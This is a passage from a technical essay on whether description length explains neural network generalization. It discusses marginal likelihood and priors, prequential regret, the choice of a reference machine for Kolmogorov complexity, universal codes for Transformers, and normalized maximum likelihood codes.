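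They then gave the larger model a different prior, in which higher frequencies have smaller coefficients, as in the process that generated the data. After seeing the 100 points, the model made almost the same predictions as before, but its marginal likelihood was now comparable to the smaller model's. The data and the set of available functions were the same, so the improvement came only from the change of code.

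This bears on the third explanation for Blier and Ollivier's result. Bayesian coding favored a model that was too small here even without any approximation, so the exact Bayesian codelength of their networks might also be long, at least with a Gaussian prior that treats all weights alike.

### Marginal likelihood and test accuracy

David MacKay used marginal likelihood to choose between networks in 1992, and *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021) revived the idea for modern architectures. It uses the Laplace approximation, which centers a single bell curve on the trained weights and sets its width by the curvature of the loss there. Lotfi and colleagues repeated its experiments with 25 convolutional and residual networks of different depths and widths, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

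They fixed the prior's width, ranked the 25 architectures by approximate marginal likelihood, and compared this ranking with the ranking by test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, with a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the two rankings were positively correlated, so networks with shorter codes tended to be more accurate. As the prior widened, the correlation turned negative and then strengthened, and at a standard deviation of 32, networks with shorter codes tended to be less accurate. The prior's width had little effect on the accuracies.

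This may be because a wider Gaussian prior lengthens the code mostly for larger networks. Increasing the prior's standard deviation from 0.1 to 32 adds up to 8.3 bits for every weight that the labels determine precisely. If larger networks also tend to be more accurate, a large enough penalty per weight reverses the ranking. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the Laplace approximation is especially sensitive to the number of weights, so with the exact marginal likelihood the ranking might reverse at a different prior width, or not at all.

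This is compatible with Blier and Ollivier's finding that the prior's variance made little difference. They were asking whether a better variance would close a gap of tens of thousands of bits between two types of code, and a change too small to do that can still reverse the order of two architectures whose codelengths are close. The two papers also used different approximations, and the one Lotfi and colleagues used penalizes extra weights more heavily.

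Alice could choose the width by minimizing the codelength and then send it to Bob. Lotfi and colleagues tested the equivalent procedure. With one width for the whole network, the correlation became positive across all 25 architectures but stayed negative among the convolutional ones. The correlation was higher with a separate width for each layer, as MacKay had observed for his much smaller networks. Lotfi and colleagues regard the number of widths as "completely arbitrary". With too few, the correlation stays negative, and if every weight had its own prior mean and variance, the prior could reproduce the trained network. They know of no general rule for choosing a number in between.

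Counting the bits needed to describe the prior gives part of such a rule. Lotfi and colleagues show that a generalization bound covering *k* priors at once has to add log *k* to the divergence, which is the length of Alice's flag. They warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the prior is tuned by gradient descent, because that searches infinitely many priors. But if Alice rounds each width to 32 bits, the search is finite, and a 30-layer network with one width per layer needs 960 bits for its widths. A separate mean for every weight would take as many bits as sending the weights. Counting the prior's bits therefore rules out the extreme case, but it doesn't show that one width per layer is better than one per network or one per unit.

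In another experiment, they fitted a curve to 50 points with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method for curve fitting. They used a small neural network as the mean of the prior and trained it by maximizing the marginal likelihood, without counting the bits needed to describe the prior. The network learned the training points, so the marginal likelihood was high, but the predictions beyond those points were confident and wrong.

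Lotfi and colleagues think the marginal likelihood is a good measure of how probable the data were before training, and they don't consider its sensitivity to the prior a defect. They object to people using it to judge how well the trained network will predict. A defender of the MDL account could accept this and still hold that short codes imply good generalization, since the Occam bound gives no guarantee about networks with long codes. But the defender then can't explain differences among accurate networks by differences in codelength without first specifying a prior.

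As a partial remedy, they propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves the early labels out of the sum. For the 25 architectures, they trained on 80% of the training images, used 5% to adjust the width of the approximation, and scored the predictions on the remaining 15%. This score correlated positively with test accuracy at every prior width they tried. The largest convolutional networks did not fit the trend. They were accurate but overconfident, and correcting their confidence improved the match between score and accuracy.

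The conditional score is computed as if Bob already has most of the labels, so it is close to a test on held-out images and no longer measures the length of a description of the dataset. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge the similarity to cross-validation and don't mind it, because they want to choose good networks. The similarity makes the score less useful for explaining generalization by compression, because a measure of how well a network predicts some unseen labels will naturally agree with how well it predicts others.

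### Regret and the generalization gap

Regret leaves out the codelength of the labels under the final model, so it comes closer than the total codelength to measuring the model alone. For a two-part code, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* shows that the regret is at least as long as the model's codeword, and close to it when there is plenty of data. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a related quantity called redundancy, which is the excess codelength relative to a code built on the distribution that generated the data. Nobody knows that distribution for photographs, so experiments with image classifiers have to use the trained network for the comparison instead.

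The regret of a two-part code still depends on the code chosen for the weights. For network A, it would be about 10,060 bits with the codebook code and 320,000 with the sparse code. The regret of a prequential code doesn't depend on that choice. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses prequential regret to estimate the description length of the final predictor, and Yang and colleagues tested how well it tracks the generalization gap.

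The experiment used 540 residual networks trained on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. The networks covered 27 configurations (three depths, three strengths of weight decay and three batch sizes), each run with four random seeds on five subsets. The prequential code had up to 40 blocks of growing size, and for each block, training continued from the previous block's network instead of starting again. The analysis measured how closely the regret followed the generalization gap, excluding networks with a training accuracy of 85% or less.

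The table compares the regret with three estimates based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A Pearson correlation measures how closely the relationship between two quantities fits a straight line, and a Spearman correlation compares only their rankings.

| Quantity | Pearson, gap in loss | Pearson, gap in error | Spearman, gap in loss | Spearman, gap in error |
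|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Information in the weights about the training set | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Information in the activations about the input, averaged over layers | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Weights and activations combined, best layer | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize the contrast between 0.92 for the regret and 0.25 for the information in the weights, the only other quantity in their comparison that measures the complexity of the model alone. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of estimating information in millions of weights. The earlier method does this by fitting a bell curve to the weights of networks trained on different subsets. If they are right, the low figure reflects a poor estimate and isn't evidence that the information in the weights is unrelated to generalization. The gap also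 resembles Blier and Ollivier's result, in which a method that relied on bell curves over weights did much worse than one that never describes the weights.

Spearman correlation is the relevant measure for ranking networks, and the regret's lead is smaller on it than on Pearson correlation. For the gap in loss, the regret has a Spearman correlation of 0.88, against 0.85 for the information in the activations, whose Pearson correlation was only 0.21. The lead is wider for the gap in error, at 0.88 against 0.74.

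The comparison is also less direct than it looks in the table, because the networks in each row have matching configurations but are not the same trained networks. Yang and colleagues copied the three baselines from a 2023 paper by Kawaguchi and colleagues and reproduced its grid of settings and image subsets. But they trained their networks block by block, while Kawaguchi and colleagues trained each network as a whole.

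One would also expect a high correlation for the regret because of how it is calculated. The regret per label is the average loss on each training label when the network first had to predict it, minus the average loss on the same labels after training. The generalization gap in loss is the average loss on test labels minus that same training loss. The first terms are similar because a label that the network hasn't trained on yet is in effect a test label. With blocks that grow by about 14% each time, networks that had already trained on at least 44% of the images predict half of the labels in the sum. The regret per label is thus close to an average of the generalization gap over smaller training sets.

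The result is still useful in practice because it shows that the regret can rank networks without any separate test images. It also fits Yang and colleagues' theorem relating the regret to a description length of the weights. But the correlation gives little independent support to the idea that short descriptions cause good generalization. A code chosen without reference to held-out predictions, such as a code for the weights, would give better support if it ranked the same 540 networks equally well.

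The correlation also held across 99 networks trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images. Three of these networks had negative regret, meaning they encoded the labels in fewer bits during training than the final network needed. All three were small, had very strong weight decay, and classified less than a quarter of the training images correctly. No description can have a negative length, so the regret can't be an upper limit on the description length of these three networks.

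## Whether there is a natural reference machine

Each reference machine has its own universal prior, which gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis and more weight to hypotheses with short programs. The invariance theorem guarantees only that any two of these priors differ by at most a constant factor, which can be enormous. Anyone who proposes one of them as the canonical code therefore needs a reason to prefer its machine.

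### Choosing a machine is choosing a prior

Solomonoff's version of the universal prior feeds the results of fair coin tosses to a universal machine *U* as its program, and defines *M*(*x*) as the probability that the output begins with the string *x*. This looks neutral between hypotheses because all input strings of the same length are equally likely. Leonid Levin's version involves an explicit choice of weights. It averages all hypotheses ν₁, ν₂, … with positive weights *w*₁, *w*₂, … that add up to at most 1. A hypothesis here is any rule that assigns probabilities to bit strings and that an algorithm can approximate from below.

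Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove that the two constructions produce exactly the same set of priors, if one ignores the empty string. In one direction, the proof splits each program for *U* into a codeword *I*(*i*), which names a machine *T*ᵢ, and a program for *T*ᵢ. Coin tosses produce the codeword with probability 2^−|*I*(*i*)|, and from then on *U* behaves like *T*ᵢ. So

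$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-|I(i)|}\,\nu_i(x),$$

where νᵢ(*x*) is the probability that *T*ᵢ, fed with coin tosses, produces output beginning with *x*. This is Levin's average, with weights that depend on the lengths of the codewords.

In the other direction, the proof starts from the weights and constructs a machine that assigns them. For example, a designer can give one hypothesis a weight of 3/4 by assigning it the codewords 0 and 10, which coin tosses produce with probabilities 1/2 and 1/4, and starting the codewords of all other hypotheses with 11. This construction works for any weights that an algorithm can approximate from below.

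A designer can build any such preference into the list of codewords, so the coin tosses are not neutral. Calling a machine natural means claiming that the weights it assigns are the right prior, which has to be defended like any other choice of prior.

Wood and colleagues also show that the main guarantee for universal priors, that their predictions converge to the truth, doesn't depend on machines. The proof needs only universal dominance, which means that for every hypothesis ν, the prior gives each string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that ν gives it. Every prior built from a universal machine is dominant, but so are some others. A universal machine fed with coin tosses may print *x* and then nothing more, so *M*(*x*) is always larger than *M*(*x*0) + *M*(*x*1). Wood and colleagues alter a dominant prior so that the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, which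 leaves no probability for printing nothing. The altered prior is still dominant, but no universal machine produces it.

### The case for natural machines

Defenders of the universal prior admit that for any string, however complex, some universal machine gives it a complexity of one bit. They regard this as a philosophical nuisance that arises only in contrived examples. Only someone who already knew the string could design such a machine, much as an engineer might wire a long arbitrary number into a computer's hardware. On this view, a natural machine has no built-in bias that makes intuitively complex strings look simple.

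They suggest a test that relies less on intuition: a machine is natural if it has a short interpreter on a reference machine that everyone accepts. Assembly language, into which computers translate other languages, might serve as the reference. If a programmer invents a language in which a single symbol stands for a long string, the translated assembly code has to contain that string, which exposes the trick. The test excludes large biases because a short interpreter cannot contain such a string.

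One test counts a machine as natural if a reference machine can simulate it with a short interpreter. But there is no agreed reference machine, and choosing the most natural one would be circular. The test also needs a limit on the interpreter's length. With binary lambda calculus as the reference and a limit of 1,000 bits, Brainfuck passes at 893 bits and LambdaLisp fails at 163,654, although few programmers would call Brainfuck the more natural language.

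Another defense is to accept that the choice of machine is arbitrary and try to make it harmless. The choice matters most when the data are short, so people using different machines could put everything they already know, perhaps all of science, in front of the new data. The combined string would be so long that the machine should have little influence on predictions of how it continues.

For neural networks, starting Bob with a library of all science would change what the codelength measures. It would measure only what the labels add to the library, just as the 208 bits for GSM8K measured only what the fine-tuned model added to Qwen2.5. The defense also has a gap, because the additive constant limits how many extra bits a machine can add in total but not when it adds them. A machine could agree with Bob's on everything in the library and then give a short code to an odd labeling of the next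 dataset, just as "grue" agrees with "green" until the chosen date. Doing this for random labels would take a very long interpreter, but doing it for an odd labeling with a simple rule, such as swapping cats and dogs from a certain image onward, might take only a few hundred bits.

### Averaging machines by how easily they emulate each other

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tries to derive a preference among reference machines from the machines themselves. He compares an ordinary machine, *U*_nice, with a rigged one, *U*_bad. Given the program 0, *U*_bad outputs a fixed string of a million coin tosses. Given a 1 followed by a program for *U*_nice, it runs that program.

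*U*_bad needs one bit to emulate *U*_nice, but *U*_nice needs about a million bits to emulate *U*_bad. Müller proposes that unnatural machines are generally hard to emulate.

He turns this idea into a random walk. After a machine has read the first bit of its program, it treats the rest as some other machine would treat a whole program. If the original machine is universal, at least one of the two possible first bits leads to another universal machine. If both do, the walk picks one by tossing a coin. Otherwise, it takes the only bit that does. It then repeats the process from the new machine. Machines that are hard to emulate should come up rarely.

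Suppose that in the long run the walk spent a fixed positive share μ(*U*) of its time at each machine *U*, wherever it started. These shares would form what mathematicians call a stationary distribution, and they could serve as weights for an average over all machines:

$$P(s) = \sum_{U} \mu(U)\,P_U(s).$$

*P*_U(*s*) is the probability that *U* outputs *s* when coin tosses generate its program. The complexity −log₂ *P*(*s*) would then not depend on the choice of machine.

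Müller proves that the walk on the set of all universal machines has no stationary distribution. His proof constructs a sequence of machines *M*₁, *M*₂, *M*₃ and so on. *M*ᵢ reads *i* bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into *M*ᵢ₊₁. Every machine in the sequence is universal, because a run of 0s makes it behave like the ordinary one. But the chance of leaving the sequence halves at each stage, so a walk that starts at *M*₁ stays in the sequence forever with probability at least

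$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac78\cdots \approx 0.289.$$

Such a walk never returns to *M*₁, and since it can reach any universal machine from any other, every machine's long-run share is zero. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus because each of its machines mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, the set contains only machines that reset to a chosen universal machine whenever a chosen string *u* appears in their input. If *u* has ten bits, the walk spends at least 1/1,024 of its time at the chosen machine. Averaging over a set like this can remove the quirks of individual machines. If the set contains, for every machine, a copy that flips all the output bits, then 10111 and 01000 have the same probability under the average. But the average still depends on the choice of *u*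 and the universal machine.

Müller also shows that no set of machines with a stationary distribution can be the uniquely natural one. A computable rule can rename every string, using each string as a new name exactly once. Applying this rule to the outputs of all the machines in such a set gives another set with a stationary distribution, in which the probabilities have moved to the renamed strings. A set that already contained all its renamed versions would avoid this ambiguity, but then infinitely many strings would have to share the same positive probability, which is impossible.

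Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail, because describing any object in bits involves a choice of names. A physicist describing a box of gas can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities. Someone describing a network has the same freedom, and swapping the codewords of a good classifier and a memorizer is also a renaming.

Müller's theorems cover only his random walk, and he argues for the wider conclusion but doesn't prove it. His argument works against any criterion that treats all renamings alike. If a criterion instead favored some names because of facts about the objects, those facts would justify the code, which is close to Norton's view that descriptive complexity is a guide only in a well-chosen language. Many renamings are also harmless, because a renaming with a 200-bit program can change complexities by only about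 200 bits.

### Convergence or computability

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two common defenses of universal priors conflict. The first is that universal priors built on different machines converge as data accumulate. For any two such priors, each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it, so they agree about which events have probability zero. A standard theorem in Bayesian statistics then implies that the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to future events almost surely shrinks to zero. Neth notes that this doesn't help in the short run, since a prior built on an odd machine may still make a 1 more likely than a 0 after a long run of 0s. But he accepts for the sake of argument that convergence in the long run is enough.

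The other defense is that although no algorithm can compute a universal prior, people can approximate one, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time.

The conflict arises because people can use only computable priors, and every computable prior predicts some computable sequence badly. Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963 by constructing such a sequence for any given computable prior *p*. The sequence starts with 0. Each later bit is 1 if *p* gives 1 a probability below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. So *p* never gives the correct later bit a probability above 1/2, and the first 101 bits together have a probability of at most 2^−100. This probability falls to zero as the sequence continues, even though a program can generate every bit by computing *p*.

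Two computable priors can have different blind spots, and then the convergence theorem no longer applies. Suppose that *p* treats every bit as a fair coin toss. Putnam's construction then gives the sequence of all 0s. Let *q* put half its weight on *p* and half on the hypothesis that every bit is 0. After twenty 0s, *p* still gives another 0 a probability of 1/2, while *q* gives it more than 0.999999. If the 0s continue, the probability that they will go on forever approaches 1 under *q* but stays at zero under *p*. These two priors are much too crude to approximate a universal prior, but serious approximations also have blind spots that may differ. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving toward maximal disagreement.

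Defenders could accept only approximations that agree about what has probability zero. Neth replies that these approximations would then all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, even though universal priors are supposed to learn any computable pattern. So a defender must either use priors that nobody can compute or give up guaranteed convergence.

Neth also considers the objection that the person really holds an uncomputable prior and uses the approximations only to report its probabilities. He agrees that this would avoid the dilemma, but doubts that a physical agent can hold such a prior, because physical agents seem able to represent and act on only computable ones.

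The dilemma counts against the claim that the universal prior's long-run behavior makes it canonical. It matters less for comparing codes on a particular dataset, because convergence in the limit cannot settle a comparison on 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. If Alice and Bob have computable priors that disagree, they can average them and get a code at most one bit longer than the better of the two. Neth's argument shows that no such combination can cover every computable sequence, however many computable priors they include.

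### A universal code for Transformers

Even if no machine is uniquely natural, researchers could look for a code for neural networks that has the same guarantee as Kolmogorov complexity. Shaw and colleagues define a two-part code as universal if, for any dataset, its shortest total codelength exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. Such a code must be able to represent every computable model *f*, and must give at least one representation of *f* a codelength of at most its Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*f*) plus a constant.

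No single Transformer (the architecture behind most language models) can meet this requirement, because it has a fixed number of layers and can read only a limited amount of input. Shaw and colleagues therefore consider a family of codes for larger and larger Transformers. Let *R* stand for a limit on the running time and memory of a reference machine *T*, and let *K*_{T,R}(*f*) be the length of the shortest program that computes *f* on *T* within this limit. The family is asymptotically optimal if the shortest codelength for labels *Y* with inputs *X* satisfies

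$$L_R(Y\mid X) \le \min_f\left[K_{T,R}(f) - \log_2 p(Y\mid X;f)\right] + c$$

for every *R* and every dataset. As the limit rises, more programs become available, and the right-hand side falls toward the codelength of a universal code.

To show that such a family exists, Shaw and colleagues build a Transformer that simulates *T*. They place extra tokens before the input and store the program in the adjustable numbers that represent these tokens. The rest of the weights act as an interpreter that runs the program on the input. A longer running time requires more layers, and a larger memory requires more tokens. They calculate the weights with ALTA, a compiler that translates symbolic programs into Transformer weights. The prior assigns a codelength of |*z*| bits to the weights for a program *z*, and probability zero to all weight settings that don't come from this construction.

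Shaw and colleagues say that their framework avoids arbitrary domain-specific priors. It still requires a choice of *T*, and changing *T* can add a constant to the description length. The interpreter also takes no bits in this construction, because it is part of the code that Alice and Bob have already agreed on.

Shaw and colleagues point out several limits of their guarantee. It applies as resources grow, and the constant becomes negligible only when the data are complex enough. For a Transformer of fixed size, the guarantee restricts the codelengths of only some of the functions it can compute. Simulating a Turing machine also wastes a Transformer's ability to do many numerical calculations at once, so they recommend more flexible priors that aren't tied to one machine. The guarantee also concerns the shortest possible codelength, which training may not find.

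They then construct a more flexible, variational code that gradient descent can optimize. Groups of weights share a prior made of several bell curves, whose positions and widths training can adjust. They prove that this code can also be asymptotically optimal if every layer uses the same weights. The number of weights then doesn't grow with the running time, and the weights for unused program tokens can stay at the prior, adding nothing to the description length.

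They tested this code on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. They compared trained Transformers with one whose weights they set by hand using ALTA. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on training strings | Accuracy on longer strings |
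|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Variational codelength | 2.8 million | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Variational codelength | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The code strongly favors the network that handles longer strings correctly, whose weights take about 1/3,200 as many bits. Training from random weights did not come close to this network, even though the training objective was the codelength itself. In a simpler experiment with a two-layer network that had to copy its input, the curves of the learned prior merged into a single peak, whereas a good hand-built solution used several narrow peaks. Shaw and colleagues suspect this is one reason training fails.

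The parity result fits the MDL account, because the network with the long description did badly on longer strings. But parity is only one task, and the short network works on longer strings because people designed it to compute parity. The result also makes it harder to use this code to explain why ordinary training succeeds on other tasks. If training fails to find a short description even when codelength is its objective, there is little reason to expect ordinary training to find one.

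Shaw and colleagues also calculated how the guarantee weakens for simpler codes. The table gives upper limits, apart from an additive constant, on the bits needed to encode the weights that run a program *z*. *S* is the number of program tokens available and *T*ₘₐₓ is the maximum running time.

| Code | Upper limit on the bits for the weights |
|---|---|
| Rounded weights, number of program tokens chosen to fit, same weights in every layer | \|*z*\| + log₂ *S* |
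| The same without rounding | a multiple of \|*z*\|, plus log₂ *S* |
| Also with a fixed number of program tokens | proportional to *S* |
| Also with separate weights in each layer | proportional to *S*, plus a term proportional to *T*ₘₐₓ |

For a program of 1,000 bits and a Transformer with room for a million program tokens, the best of these codes needs about 1,020 bits plus the constant. If each program bit takes 32 bits without rounding, the limit rises to about 32,000 bits. If the number of tokens is also fixed, it rises to 32 million. In the last two rows, the limit depends on the size of the network, not on the complexity of what it computes. Skipping the rounding is also worse than changing the reference machine, because it multiplies the program's length instead of adding a constant. Like the machine that requires every program twice, it can change which network has the shortest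 total description.

Where the network stores the program also matters. If it stores the program in the weights of its ordinary layers instead of in extra tokens, the upper limit on the number of bits in Shaw and colleagues' construction grows with the square of |*z*|, so a 1,000-bit program could take on the order of a million bits. They suggest that the usual methods of compressing such layers may therefore have poor guarantees. But these are all upper limits, and a better construction might need fewer bits.

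### Whether an architecture is another programming language

Shaw and colleagues designed a prior to make Transformers behave like a universal machine. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) asks whether an architecture already behaves like one under a simple prior. If so, replacing programs with networks would be almost like switching from one programming language to another.

He considers a learner that starts with a uniform prior over all weight settings in a large box and predicts each label by Bayesian averaging. For a reference network with weights *w*\*, he defines its description length to precision ε as

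$$C(w^*,\varepsilon) = -\log_2\frac{\text{volume of weights that match } w^* \text{ to within } \varepsilon}{\text{volume of the whole box}}.$$

To match *w*\*, a weight setting must give every label of every possible input a log-probability within ε bits of the one that *w*\* gives. If one part in 2^1000 of the box matches, the description length is 1,000 bits. Weights that don't affect the output add nothing to the description length, because they can take any value.

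Bushnaq proves that the learner's expected total loss on *N* labels, in bits, is at most the reference network's expected loss plus *C*(*w*\*, ε) + *N*ε. The proof keeps only the matching weight settings in the average. Together they have a prior probability of 2^−*C*, and each loses at most ε bits more than *w*\* on every label. With a description length *C* of 1,000 bits, ε = 0.01 and 50,000 labels, the learner loses at most 1,500 bits more than the reference network, or 0.03 bits per label.

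Unlike the Occam bound, this result does not require the inputs to come independently from one source. The bound would still hold if a classifier learned from outdoor photographs and was then tested on indoor ones. However, the matching networks must agree with *w*\* on all possible inputs, not just on average over typical ones, which can make the description longer. The bound is also limited to ideal Bayesian averaging, so it gives no direct guarantee for a network trained by gradient descent.

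Bushnaq proves a similar bound for a learner that averages over programs on a universal machine with limited time and memory. Switching to another such machine adds only the length of an interpreter to the bound, provided the new machine has somewhat more time and memory. He also makes two conjectures about switching between programs and networks.

Under the conjecture about switching from networks to programs, the program learner would do about as well as any network *w*\*. Its extra loss would be at most the sum of *C*(*w*\*, ε), the length of a program that describes the architecture, and a small amount per label for limited precision. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any architecture as precisely as needed.

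The converse conjecture is that the network learner can do about as well as any program. Its extra loss would be at most the program's length, plus the length of a description of the universal machine within the network, plus *N*ε. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable numbers, including polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials behaves much like a prior over programs.

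The conjecture might still hold for architectures that can simulate a universal machine with limited resources, such as recurrent networks and Transformers that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Bushnaq at first thought that this ability would be enough, but he could not prove it for Transformers. The proof is difficult because the simulation must work whatever values in the box its unused weights take. His attempts kept producing bounds in which the program's length is multiplied by a number greater than 1.

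If nobody can remove that factor, the extra loss relative to a program will grow with the program's length, as it does for Shaw and colleagues' code without rounding. The invariance theorem allows only a fixed additive difference in description length between programming languages, so such an architecture would not count as one more language. A proof without the factor would show that the architecture matches other universal machines to within a constant, but would not be a reason to prefer its prior to theirs.

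## Codes chosen by worst-case regret

Statisticians have a candidate for a canonical code that needs neither a reference machine nor a prior over weights. Alice and Bob first agree on a class of models, such as all networks with a certain architecture. A code's regret on a set of labels is the number of extra bits it uses compared with the best model in the class, chosen after the labels are known. They then choose the code whose largest regret over all possible sets of labels is as small as possible.

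### The normalized maximum likelihood code

Shtarkov found this code in 1987. For each possible sequence of labels *y*, take the highest probability that any model in the class gives it. These maximum likelihoods usually add up to more than 1, because different models are best for different sequences, so they don't define a code. Dividing each of them by their sum gives the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) code:

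$$p_{\text{NML}}(y) = \frac{\max_\theta p_\theta(y)}{\sum_{y'} \max_\theta p_\theta(y')}.$$

The NML code's regret is the same for every sequence: log₂ of the denominator in the NML distribution. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, call this number the complexity of the class. No other code has a smaller worst-case regret. The probabilities that a code assigns to the sequences add up to at most 1, and those of the NML code add up to exactly 1, so a different code must give at least one sequence a lower probability than the NML code does. Its regret on that sequence is therefore larger than the NML code's.

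For example, when a coin is tossed twice, the class contains a coin for every probability θ of heads. The best coin for two heads always lands heads and gives that sequence probability 1, and the same holds for two tails with a coin that always lands tails. The best coin for one head and one tail is fair and gives each order probability 1/4. The maximum likelihoods of the four sequences are therefore 1, 1/4, 1/4 and 1, which sum to 5/2.

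| Code | Probability of HH (same for TT) | Regret (bits) | Probability of HT (same for TH) | Regret (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.250 | 2.00 | 0.250 | 0.00 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior on θ | 0.333 | 1.58 | 0.167 | 0.58 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.375 | 1.42 | 0.125 | 1.00 |
| NML | 0.400 | 1.32 | 0.100 | 1.32 |

The formula contains no prior, so nobody has to choose one. Rissanen considered the NML code the purest form of MDL and used other codes only where it was too hard to calculate. Grünwald and Roos add that the NML code treats all the models in the class alike and doesn't require any of them to be true. Where a prior is more convenient, the same principle supports using the Jeffreys prior in the table, which gives more weight to values of θ where small changes alter the predictions a lot. For well-behaved classes, the Bayesian code with this prior becomes almost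 indistinguishable from the NML code as the data grow.

The NML code also avoids the problem of rescaled weights, because its codelength depends only on which predictions the class can make, not on how the weights are written.

Alice and Bob still have to agree on the class and on how many labels she will send. Two heads have probability 0.4 if there are only two tosses and about 0.397 if a third follows, which is a harmless difference. The choice of class is also harmless as long as the class is small. For 1,000 coin tosses, the complexity is only about 5.3 bits.

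### Networks that can fit every labeling

For large networks, the NML code gives a useless result. Suppose that for each of the *K*ⁿ ways to label *n* images, some weight setting gives that labeling a probability of 1, or as close to 1 as we like. Then every maximum likelihood is 1, the denominator is *K*ⁿ, and every labeling takes

$$-\log_2 \frac{1}{K^n} = n\log_2 K$$

bits. This is the uniform code. The CIFAR-10 labels take 166 kbits, exactly as many as without a network, and so do random labels.

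The assumption is realistic for networks that can memorize random labels. Once a network predicts the label of every training image, scaling up the weights of its last layer pushes the probabilities it assigns to those labels toward 1.

The argument still holds if the network can't fit every labeling. If it can fit only a fraction *f* of them, the denominator is still at least *f K*ⁿ, so the code saves at most log₂(1/*f*) bits. The code could halve the codelength of the CIFAR-10 labels only if the network could fit at most one labeling in 2^83,000. Zhang and colleagues drew random labels and their network memorized them, which would have been practically impossible if *f* were that small.

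The worst-case principle picks out a single code, but that code gives no compression that could explain generalization. The prequential code encoded the same labels in only 45.3 kbits. This is possible because its regret can be large on labelings that look nothing like real ones, whereas the NML code must limit regret equally on all labelings.

A version for single predictions has the same problem. For each label a test image might have, *Deep pNML* (2019) adds the image to the training set with that label and trains the network a little further. It then divides the probability that each retrained network gives its label by the sum of these probabilities over all labels. If further training could always raise a label's probability to 1, each of ten classes would get 1/10. The prediction is informative only if the extra training does not raise every label's probability to 1, so the prediction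 depends on the starting weights, the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of steps.

Less flexible models don't have this problem. For linear regression with no more parameters than examples, *Distribution Free Uncertainty for the Minimum Norm Solution of Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2021) gives a formula for the regret of the single-prediction version. The regret is small if the new input lies along directions in which the training inputs vary a lot, because one more example can't move the fitted line much there.

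### Luckiness functions

The usual repair is to multiply each likelihood by a number *v*(θ) before taking the maximum:

$$p_v(y) = \frac{\max_\theta p_\theta(y)\,v(\theta)}{\sum_{y'} \max_\theta p_\theta(y')\,v(\theta)}.$$

The function *v*, called a luckiness function, can't be negative, but unlike a prior it doesn't have to add up to 1. Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, amounts to choosing a *v* that shrinks as the weights grow. According to *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023), networks can fit random labels only with weights of large norm. A luckiness function of this kind should therefore give true labels a shorter code than random ones, which the plain NML code could not do.

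How much shorter depends on how steeply *v* falls, which is as free a choice as the choice of a prior. If *v* is a prior over a grid of weights, the denominator is at most 1, and the result is the two-part code with that prior, possibly a little shortened. A critic can also rig *v*, just as they can rig a list of codewords. Let *v* be 1 for weights that memorize one particular random labeling and *K*^−*n* for all other weights. The denominator is then below 2, so the chosen labeling takes less than one bit, and every other labeling takes about as many bits as under the uniform code.

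Grünwald and Roos admit that the choice "often contains a subjective element", but defend it on two grounds. The first is that a luckiness function expresses a hope rather than a belief. A Bayesian who gives sparse models a high prior probability considers them likely to be true, or at least expects the best predictions from acting as if they were. Someone who gives them high luckiness only hopes that a few variables will already predict reasonably well. If they do, the regret is small even with little data. Otherwise, good results require more data. People can therefore choose *v* for practical reasons without claiming to know anything about the world.

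The other reason is that there is often a best default. If a constant *v* gives a finite complexity and nobody has relevant knowledge, it is usually preferable because it has the smallest worst-case regret. For many models of unbounded data, such as bell curves with an unknown center, a constant *v* gives an infinite complexity. Alice can then set aside the first *m* observations and let *v*(θ) be the probability θ assigns to them. Grünwald recommends this default in his 2007 book on MDL.

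Neither default compresses the labels when the networks can fit any labeling. A constant *v* leads back to the uniform code. If Alice sets aside the first 40,000 CIFAR-10 labels, then whatever the last 10,000 are, some network fits all 50,000, so the last 10,000 still take 10,000 × log₂ 10 = 33.2 kbits. To compress them, Alice has to choose a *v* that favors some of the networks that fit her first 40,000 labels over others, and the worst-case principle doesn't determine which ones.

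The first defense is sound advice for choosing models, but it doesn't explain why a given luckiness function should suit real image labels.

### A complexity measure that doesn't count parameters

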